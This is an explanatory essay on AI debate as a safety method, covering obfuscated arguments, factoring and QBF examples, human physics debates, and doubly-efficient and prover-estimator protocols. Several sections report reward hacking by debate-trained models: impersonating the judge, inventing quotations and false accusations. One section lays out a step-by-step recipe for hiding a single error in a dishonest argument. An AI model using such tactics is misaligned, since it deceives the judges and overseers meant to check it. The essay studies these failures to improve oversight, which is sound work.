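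Measured proof sizes probably understate the difficulty, because a solver that runs out of time leaves no proof to measure. But a timeout doesn't show that the winning moves are complicated. CAQE's core procedure would also time out on large equality formulas, where a player can win by copying the opponent's moves. Solver benchmarks don't test whether training would lead a debater to discover such a simple strategy.

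A QBF specifies every legal move, and a program can evaluate the matrix to see who won, but in a natural-language debate, such as one over whether a medical trial supports its conclusion, the debaters can introduce new considerations and the judge may misread them. Interactive certification is even harder to apply to such debates because, like cross-examination of the judge's circuit, it would need an exact formula for the judge's decisions. We therefore can't use solver data to estimate how long an honest argument in English has to be or how often a debater would find it, and need experiments with debaters and judges instead.

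## Can an honest debater know the answer and still be out-argued?

An honest debater can know the right answer and still lose, because winning may require pointing to the exact step where the opponent's argument goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this by supporting a false conclusion with a long argument in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so both know the argument contains an error, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

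Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best moves in a debate might take too much computation to find. The new observation was that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose, using arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### What the judge sees

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 1,000-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, but all the steps look equally plausible. Bob can say only that one step must be wrong and that each has a 0.1% chance of being it. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are correct.

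Now suppose Alice's answer is true and all 1,000 steps are correct. This time Bob is lying, but he can say exactly the same thing as in the first debate. The judge again checks ten steps and finds them all correct.

Changing who gets the benefit of the doubt doesn't help. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has shown an error, Alice wins the first debate with a false answer. If the judge rejects every long argument that might contain an error, Bob wins the second.

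Bob's failure to find an error would count as evidence for Alice if the judge knew that errors in arguments like hers are easy to find. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a condition that the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the honest debater's reason for believing it may be hard to explain, such as an intuition from having seen many similar problems.

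Random checks are enough for some arguments. If wrong arguments of some kind always have errors in at least 10% of their steps, 44 random checks will find an error with probability 99%. If an argument has a single error in a million steps, 44 checks have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would still hold despite a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no such justification.

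### Composite but not factored

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

Showing that a number N is composite doesn't require finding its factors. If N is a prime above 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A few composite numbers pass this test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test detects them too, and repeating it makes the probability of error as small as one likes. Each run takes a few thousand multiplications for a 2,048-bit number. By contrast, nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the factors on an ordinary computer.

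In the debate, Alice claims that N is prime and gives two reasons: N has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. She chooses X so that a factor is about equally likely to be on either side. Bob has run the primality test and knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he has to say which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Alice divides the range into several intervals, claims that none of them contains a factor, and then does the same with whichever interval Bob picks.

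When N is the product of two factors, the smaller is at most √N, so the debaters only need to search up to √N. For N = 91, the range is 2 to 9. Alice splits it into 2–5 and 6–9, and Bob disputes 6–9. She splits that into 6–7 and 8–9, and he disputes 6–7. He then picks 7, and the judge divides 91 by 7 and declares Bob the winner.

RSA-2048 would take about 1,000 such choices. The debate is still short, and the judge still does one division at the end. But choosing correctly every time would give Bob a factor of N, so any reliable way of choosing is also a way to factor N. If he guesses, his chance of being right every time is about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

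### The same debate as a formula

Halving a range until one number is left amounts to naming that number one binary digit at a time. We can therefore write the debate as the formula

∀d (d does not divide N),

where d ranges from 2 to √N and each of its bits is a universal variable. (A few existential variables at the end record the steps of the division.) When N is composite, the formula is false and Bob, the universal player, is honest. He can decide whether the formula is true by testing whether N is prime, but he can win only by naming a factor. This translation into a QBF, and what follows from it, is an inference and doesn't come from the literature on debate.

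The formula has a short refutation in Q-resolution. Someone who knows a factor p can set d to p, work through the division one gate at a time, and delete the universal literals at the end. The number of lines is roughly proportional to the number of gates in the division circuit. The equality formulas are the opposite, because their Q-resolution refutations are exponentially long but their winning moves only copy a bit. Proof size therefore doesn't reveal the factoring problem, since the transcript and the shortest refutation are both of manageable length even though the honest moves are infeasible to compute.

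If factoring is infeasible, Bob cannot feasibly write a refutation from the primality test without knowing p in a proof system with strategy extraction. From any refutation in Q-resolution, or in extended Frege with universal reduction, he could quickly extract a winning choice of d, which is a factor of N. Bob's knowledge that N is composite resembles the proof that the first player wins at Hex, which shows that winning moves exist without providing them.

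For a single N, the winning move is one fixed number, so a tiny circuit could have it built in. Letting the opponent choose N removes this shortcut:

∀N ∃d (N is prime, or d divides N and 1 < d < N).

This formula is true for numbers of any given length above 1, because every composite number has a factor. Alice is now the honest player, and her certificate must contain a circuit that factors every composite number of that length. It is easy to decide whether N is composite, but hard to find the factor she must play. In the formula ∀x ∃b (b = L(x)), by contrast, finding the honest player's move was as hard as answering the question under debate.

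### Is RSA-2048 still safe?

AI systems have helped break factoring records this year. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys in November, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure. On December 1, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it would be about 35 billion times harder than the September record.

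Then, on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement announcing that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public, but it doesn't name the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. So it neither confirms nor rules out an advance on RSA-2048. The debate example doesn't depend on that number, since a liar can choose a longer one, but it would fail if someone found a factoring algorithm that is fast at every length.

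### How special is factoring?

Barnes and Christiano don't believe the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look very different. Bob could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is stronger evidence than his failure to find a factor. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments of the form "there is no factor in this range". A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't verify the honest side's whole argument, which seems feasible for a primality test.

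Comments on a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, raise a more general doubt. The liar has to spread a small chance of error over many steps. This is easy with factors, but for most subjects it might be difficult, and recognisably so. One reply agrees that factoring is unusual because the gap between knowing nothing and having a factor is so wide. Weaker cases are common. For example, when the question is which plan is best, Alice may know that more work would turn up a better plan than the one she defends. But Bob can then win by doing that work, and the judge can test an answer by checking whether it changes when one side gets more computing time.

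Barnes and Christiano think that in practice some dishonest arguments are much harder to distinguish from honest ones, and they mention incorrect mathematical proofs that experts accepted for years.

### Hiding one error among a thousand claims

They also give an example in formal logic. To defend a false claim P, the liar picks another statement M and asserts both "M" and "M implies P". Together these would establish P, but exactly one of them is false. If M is true, the false one is "M implies P", and otherwise it is "M". If Bob doesn't know whether M is true, he can't tell which one to attack.

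The liar now splits both assertions again. One of them is true, and it has to split into two true statements so that no new error appears. The liar therefore chooses a statement B and uses "B implies P" as M, which gives the parts "B implies P" and "(B implies P) implies P". If P is true, both parts are true whatever B is. If P is false, the first part is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false.

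After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements and exactly one is false. If the statements the liar introduces behave like hidden coin tosses, each of the 1,024 is equally likely to be the false one. The construction works only if neither debater can find out how the coins landed. If Bob could tell whether each new statement was true as it came up, he would trace the error to a single statement in ten steps.

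The recipe for ordinary language has the same structure:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
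5. Do the same for the new claims.

After many rounds, the liar either is defending something true or has collected many substantial false claims that, used as assumptions, make a false conclusion easy to defend.

### What debaters with limited time can establish

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE, assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could come close to this limit by representing a huge argument compactly and unpacking only the parts in dispute. They now consider this too optimistic, and write that if the debaters run in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA".

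MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a powerful wizard who supplies proofs and a king with limited time who checks them. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if a polynomial-time checker who may toss coins can verify short proofs of "yes":

- If the answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length convinces the checker with probability at least ⅔.
- If the answer is no, every proof fails with probability at least ⅔.

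NP is the special case in which the checker tosses no coins and never makes a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano present the limit as an analogy, not a theorem, but a simple argument that is not in their post shows why we should expect something like it. Suppose the honest debater, whichever side that is, can always win with a known polynomial-time strategy. Then anyone can answer the question by playing the honest strategy for each side against the other and seeing who wins, so the question is in P. MA also allows for a short proof that the debaters have but could not have found in the time available during the debate. They might have found it in training, for instance. A reader's comment on the post suggests a debate that could use such a proof. Each debater first writes out a detailed argument in terms the judge understands, and the opponent looks for a contradiction or an unsupported statement.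 An opponent with enough time to read the whole argument can check every step, so obfuscation fails. One of the researchers replies that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down, which gives MA instead of PSPACE.

Restricting the debaters to polynomial time therefore brings back the dependence on short proofs that interaction had removed. If they can establish only claims with short proofs that a randomized verifier can check, they can settle every QBF only if PSPACE equals MA, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

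A question can be hard for one proof system and still be in MA. The equality formulas, for example, are hard for QU-resolution, but they have short refutations in richer systems, which can serve as MA proofs. A question is outside MA only if no proof format gives it short, checkable evidence.

An argument of polynomial length can also be too long in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Justifying one of these shortcuts in steps that a person can check might take an argument about as long as the whole training dataset. Debate was supposed to avoid writing out the whole argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check, for a million in total. If Bob can point to the faulty step, Alice expands only that step, and the debaters write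 2,000 steps in total. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob doesn't know which step to pick, and finding the error may mean expanding all 1,000.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, and the expert may trust them because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

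### Debates about physics

The evidence that people can build such arguments comes from experiments that began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In these experiments, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two people who understood a problem well debated it before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful use of concepts but little calculation. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

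The team aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show. Later judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

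The first debates were free exchanges of short messages and didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from weak points. The team then made the format stricter. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and the judge decided the debate on the final round.

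This made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a liar could reinterpret an earlier claim to suit the current dispute. The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

These changes did not prevent obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct them for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each claim in a tree branches into the claims that support it. In the dishonest trees, the early branches don't show which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easier way to find it than to look at every claim.

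Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for honest arguments, which were long and fragile too. Two of these had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. They say this is probably too much to ask.

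These are worked examples, and they don't measure how often debate fails. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the reply was "Not systematically". A flaw that one small team couldn't find quickly might be obvious to a better physicist. But the team was trying to make debate work, and it had fixed several other problems before it got stuck on this one.

### Debates between language models

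Experiments with language models have mostly measured the accuracy of the judges or of the debaters' answers. None appears to have tested directly whether an honest model loses when it can't find the error in its opponent's argument.

The early results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people about passages of text didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge has access to the same information as the debaters, debate does not do significantly better than asking a weak model for the answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to debate made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had not achieved.

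Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In the debate condition, Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticised it. In the comparison condition, the judge assessed Alice's solution without any criticism from Bob. The researchers had the correct answers but didn't use them for training in either condition.

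Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, she did this almost every time, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, versus 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

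The same experiment shows that a debater with the right answer can lose to much cruder tactics than obfuscation. In early trials without a word limit, Bob learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to cap his criticisms. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal from Alice partly offset this. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Bob using bold type and capital letters to announce supposedly catastrophic flaws. They care mainly about whether Alice's first answer is correct, since they would use only that answer after training, but they list Bob's behaviour as a serious limitation.

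Another part of the study comes closer to the problem of knowing an answer but being unable to defend it. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on fixed solutions whose correctness they knew. He learned to classify the solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Bob's slow improvement was a failure to persuade and doesn't show that he couldn't locate the errors.

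The setup couldn't easily have revealed obfuscation in any case. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, whatever the quality of her reasoning, so finding a faulty step didn't always settle the debate. Most of the experiments also had only one round of criticism, and Alice never had to break a claim into smaller claims for Bob to choose from.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* covers code and logic as well as mathematics, but it too measures how well the judge recognises correct solutions. It found that rebuttals gave the judge no further help beyond a solution and an opening criticism. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, come closest to this question. They trained language models in prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report problems with the incentives, even though they carefully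 matched the rewards to the theory.

To test this directly, researchers would need questions that a model can answer confidently by one method while its opponent argues by another, as with primality and factoring. They could then plant a single error in the opponent's argument and vary how hard it is to find. If the honest model won less often as the error became harder to find, but stayed equally confident in its answer, obfuscation would be the likely cause.

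### Would stronger debaters find the error?

Supporters of debate can answer that a strong debater searches an argument selectively, as a good Go player considers a few promising moves and ignores the rest of an enormous game tree. A debater who understands a subject might sense where a false argument goes wrong and follow a short path to the mistake. The refuter also has an easier job than the liar, since one clear error is enough to defeat the whole argument.

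This works when the knowledge that gives the debater the answer also helps locate the error. The primality test gives only the answer. Barnes and Christiano fear the same will happen with models whose concepts let them answer a question quickly but don't match the structure of the opponent's argument. Greater ability may not help either, because in self-play the liar improves along with the honest debater. If the honest debater learns to factor 896-bit numbers, the liar can ask about a 2,048-bit one.

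The honest debater might instead argue that the opponent's approach is suspicious. In the comments on their post, one of the researchers calls this the obvious next step but worries that the reasons will be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel, from having solved many problems, that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another won't. Debate is better suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from patterns in data, which is where language models get much of what they know.

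Researchers disagree about how much obfuscation will matter. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (January 2021), Rohin Shah was unsure whether it would be a problem in practice and suggested that general techniques for making models robust might deal with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training could well drive debaters towards obfuscation in some settings, because it emerged naturally in the physics debates.

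## Which debate protocols limit the honest side's work, and at what price?

Obfuscation works because the liar chooses how to break a claim into parts, while the honest debater has to find the part that is wrong. Doubly-efficient debate removes that choice by requiring whoever makes a claim to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Prover-estimator debate still lets the liar break up claims, but the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Researchers have proved that honest debaters with limited computing power can win under both protocols. However, both protocols exclude, or barely reward, some correct arguments.

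### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as an oracle that answers short yes-or-no questions. The debate is about the result of a procedure M, which finishes within T steps and may consult the oracle. M could be a computer program, or a plan in ordinary language that sends some questions to an expert. Alice says M's result is "yes", and Bob disputes it.

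Their definition sets three limits: how long an honest debater may compute, how long the judge may compute, and how many questions the judge may put to the oracle. It also fixes two constants, c above ½ and s below ½, and requires that:

- if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does;
- if the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts to at most s, whatever Alice does.

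A debate protocol is doubly efficient when honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of oracle questions must grow more slowly than the length of the input, and ideally stay constant.

Cross-examination meets these conditions. It works as it does for the judge's circuit, except that Alice writes out the record of M's run, one bit per step. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, querying the oracle when the step calls for human judgment. An honest debater has to run M just once, either to write the record or to find the first wrong bit in Alice's record.

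A liar can't obfuscate here because the debaters agree on M beforehand. If M is a primality test, the liar from the factoring example has to write out the test and falsify one of its few thousand multiplications. Bob can find the false one by running the test himself.

During training, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge's questions go to human raters. The amount of human labour therefore depends on how many questions the judge asks, which is few, rather than on the length of the argument. After training, no person takes part, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

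### When people disagree about a step

Human raters often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. If each of T steps uses a probability that is off by about 1/T, the errors can add up and substantially change the chance of a "yes" at the end.

The protocol for this case requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probability of every oracle answer by at most δ changes the probability that M outputs "yes" by at most Kδ. In each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two numbers, and drop any whole part. If either of them picked at random, the result is random, so neither can rig it. The next bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. Bob may stop the debate at any step to dispute her probability,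 and the judge then samples the oracle's answers to check whether her probability is close enough.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out one study and says there is a ¾ probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the fraction who find one is close enough to ¾.

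The table gives the bounds, where S is the memory M uses and l is the length of an oracle question. With a deterministic oracle, the honest side always wins. With a random one, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap between them.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
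| Deterministic, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random answers, K-Lipschitz | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |
| Deterministic, with a written solution | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random answers, with a written solution | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The first row uses the midpoint game from the proof that debate decides PSPACE. The judge has to read whole configurations of M's memory, so the judge's work depends on S.

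A bound of O(K²) can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed probability takes about 20 million samples when K = 1. These constants were chosen to make the proof work and can probably be lowered, but the theorem only guarantees that the number of samples doesn't grow with T.

K can also grow with T. Suppose M's result is "yes" only if T separate questions all get a "yes", and each of them does so with certainty. Lowering every probability to 1 − δ lowers the chance of an overall "yes" by almost Tδ, so K is about T. The judge may then need on the order of T² questions to settle a dispute about a procedure that asks only T. (This example is not in the paper.)

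### The price of a written argument

In the last two versions in the table, Alice first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness, and M checks it. The witness can be a plan with a step-by-step justification. The debaters' time limits don't include the work of finding the witness.

These protocols require that a polynomial-length argument exists and that a person with enough patience can check all of it. The witness versions cover NP and MA, with human judgment added as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano expected the same limit for debaters who run in polynomial time. The protocols don't cover questions without short proofs, including the truth of some QBFs unless PSPACE equals MA.

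Proof size therefore matters directly in this kind of debate, although the connection to QBF refutations is an inference, not a published result. If Alice claims that a QBF is false, she can offer a refutation as her witness, with a proof checker as M. Both debaters must then work through the whole refutation, so refuting large equality formulas is infeasible if the checker accepts only clauses but feasible if it accepts Frege lines.

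Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two more limitations. The debaters have to predict human judgments very accurately, and the theorems don't cover a judge who is wrong about some questions. They also ask whether a protocol could keep the honest side efficient without requiring a written argument.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to limit the honest side's work. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q sub-claims, and a fixed rule determines the claim's truth from theirs, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true". She can do this d times in a row, until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the sub-claims instead of having to say which one is false, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

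The rewards depend on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to errors in their parts. Before the first round, she answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces a "yes" or "no", and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer. The rounds then count down from d to 1, and round k has a stake of 1/ρᵏ:

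1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. She breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q ways in which the sub-claims could be true or false.
4. A random draw from Bob's distribution selects one of these combinations, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
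5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the stake times the verdict minus Bob's probability from the previous round. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim to debate next. Bob's probability for it is the one implied by his distribution.

After round 1, a human judgment replaces the random verdict, and the stake is 1. A fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this judgment, so she can't adapt the evidence to what has been said.

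The fifth step penalizes Bob for inconsistency. If he first gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 60%, Alice gains 0.3 times the stake on average by having said "too high".

### Stability and the corrected theorem

For the honest side to win, Alice must know the right answer to every sub-claim in her argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Her argument must also be ρ-stable. Suppose random answers, in any combination, replace the true answers to the sub-claims, and each is wrong with probability at most ε. For every ε > 0, her argument's verdict on the main claim must then be wrong with probability at most ρε.

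In their example, the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Changing the answer requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a ¼ chance of being wrong, and the answer is certain to change. No other way of choosing the errors has a larger effect on the answer for the same error rate, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

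An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each sub-claim is given whether the previous ones are true. This led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026, which instead limits how much each sub-claim's overall, or marginal, probability can change. A small change in marginal probabilities can come with a large change in conditional ones. Suppose two sub-claims are true, but Bob says there is a 99% chance that both are true and a 1% chance that both are false. Each marginal probability is off by only one percentage point, but given that the first sub-claim is false, Bob gives the second no chance of being true.

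### What honesty pays

The corrected theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, is a lower bound on what an honest Alice can earn. If her argument is provable on all but a fraction γ of questions and stable on all but a fraction γ, she has a strategy that earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions. Bob can't prevent this, however much computing power he has.

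To see why, suppose Bob's probability for the original question is off by ε. If he stays consistent, stability implies that he is off by at least ε/ρ on at least one sub-claim. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks the sub-claim with the largest error. After d rounds, the error may have shrunk to ε/ρᵈ, but the stake has grown to 1. Bob therefore loses at least ε/ρᵈ in the final check, while his original lie gained him at most ε/ρ^(d+1) in the opening draw.

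The second part, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For each of her strategies and each η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. His strategy is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and each of its gates may call on strategies of the kind available to Alice. If η is small enough, an Alice who answers 20% of questions wrongly earns about 20% less than one who is always right.

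Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is too delicate or contains claims that nobody can decide, Bob can still hold down her payoff, so the protocol errs toward rejecting correct arguments rather than accepting wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly in any approximate equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it, provided that η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and the other conditions fail rarely enough.

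To show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof starts with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then repeatedly corrects his probabilities. Whenever a small test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. After O(2^q/δ²) corrections, no such test can distinguish them from the truth by δ or more. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. But the finished circuit only has to apply the corrections, so it is much smaller than the computation needed to find them. As with a short refutation, a good strategy can exist without training discovering it.

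### One hidden flaw

A one-round example shows how Bob can deal with an error he can't find. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that would all have to be true. One is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every combination in his distribution makes the main claim false, so he is consistent and Alice earns nothing from that check. She then has to pick a sub-claim, which Bob says is 90% likely to be true. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is zero.

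Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice says "too low" and gains 0.1 every time. The judge still can't tell from one debate whether a sub-claim that turned out to be true came from an honest argument or an obfuscated one. Over many debates, though, honest debaters score higher, so training can favor honesty.

The numbers are simplified, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues reason the same way about q sub-claims, where Bob's error on the one Alice picks is about 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 1/q². The honest Alice's advantage is small for the same reason and can become tiny in a long argument.

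### A proof in which every step must hold

A long mathematical proof is a hard case because one wrong step can make it worthless. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's theorem to a way of splitting proofs that the paper describes.

Take a proof with T steps. Alice divides it into two halves and claims that both are correct, then divides one of the halves again, and so on. This gives q = 2 and d = log₂ T. If each half is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2ε, and it reaches 2ε when the two errors never occur together. So ρ = 2. The guaranteed payoff for honesty is

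1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/2^(log₂ T + 1) = 1/(2T).

For a proof with about a million steps, that is one in two million. To remove the incentive to lie, η has to be smaller than this. The factor 1/η² in the bound on the size of Bob's circuit is then more than 4 × 10¹², before multiplying by the other factors. Reading the million steps would be far less work for Bob. The bound only gives a sufficient size, so a smaller circuit might also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob would save any work.

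Splitting the proof into more parts doesn't help. With ten parts, ρ is 10 and d is log₁₀ T, so ρᵈ is still T and the payoff falls to 1/(10T).

Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose each claim is true if more than half of its 12 sub-claims are true, and at every level eight are true and four are false. Overturning a claim then takes changing two of the eight true sub-claims, so ρ is 4, as in the drug example. The table compares this with the two ways of splitting a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal.

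| Argument | q | ρ | d | Claims at the bottom (qᵈ) | ρᵈ | Guaranteed honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof split into halves | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 2,097,152 |
| Proof split into tenths | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Evidence, eight of 12 in favour | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2,985,984 | 4,096 | 1 in 16,384 |

Even the evidence-based argument may require a lot of work from Bob. His bound grows like ρ^(2d), because η has to shrink along with the payoff, while the number of claims at the bottom grows like qᵈ. The theorem therefore guarantees that his work grows more slowly than the number of bottom claims only when ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, that requires more than 16 pieces of evidence per claim. With 18 pieces, the factor 2^(3q) in his bound is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. This factor doesn't grow with the depth of the argument, but it rules out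 a practical guarantee for arguments of ordinary size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by arguing that we should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. This is reasonable for drug studies, but the main example in the earlier paper on doubly-efficient debate was a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest, if arguments divide cleanly into these two parts.

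### Sampling the sub-claims

Li and colleagues, who also worked on prover-estimator debate, have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is more sensitive than ρ allows, in which case she loses at once, or chooses a sub-claim to debate next.

Bob can look for an error by checking a paper at random, without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support her, when in fact no majority does. She must then have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob catches her with probability at least ¼ by checking a random paper from her two thirds. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one is enough to overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object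 to such an argument instead of checking them.

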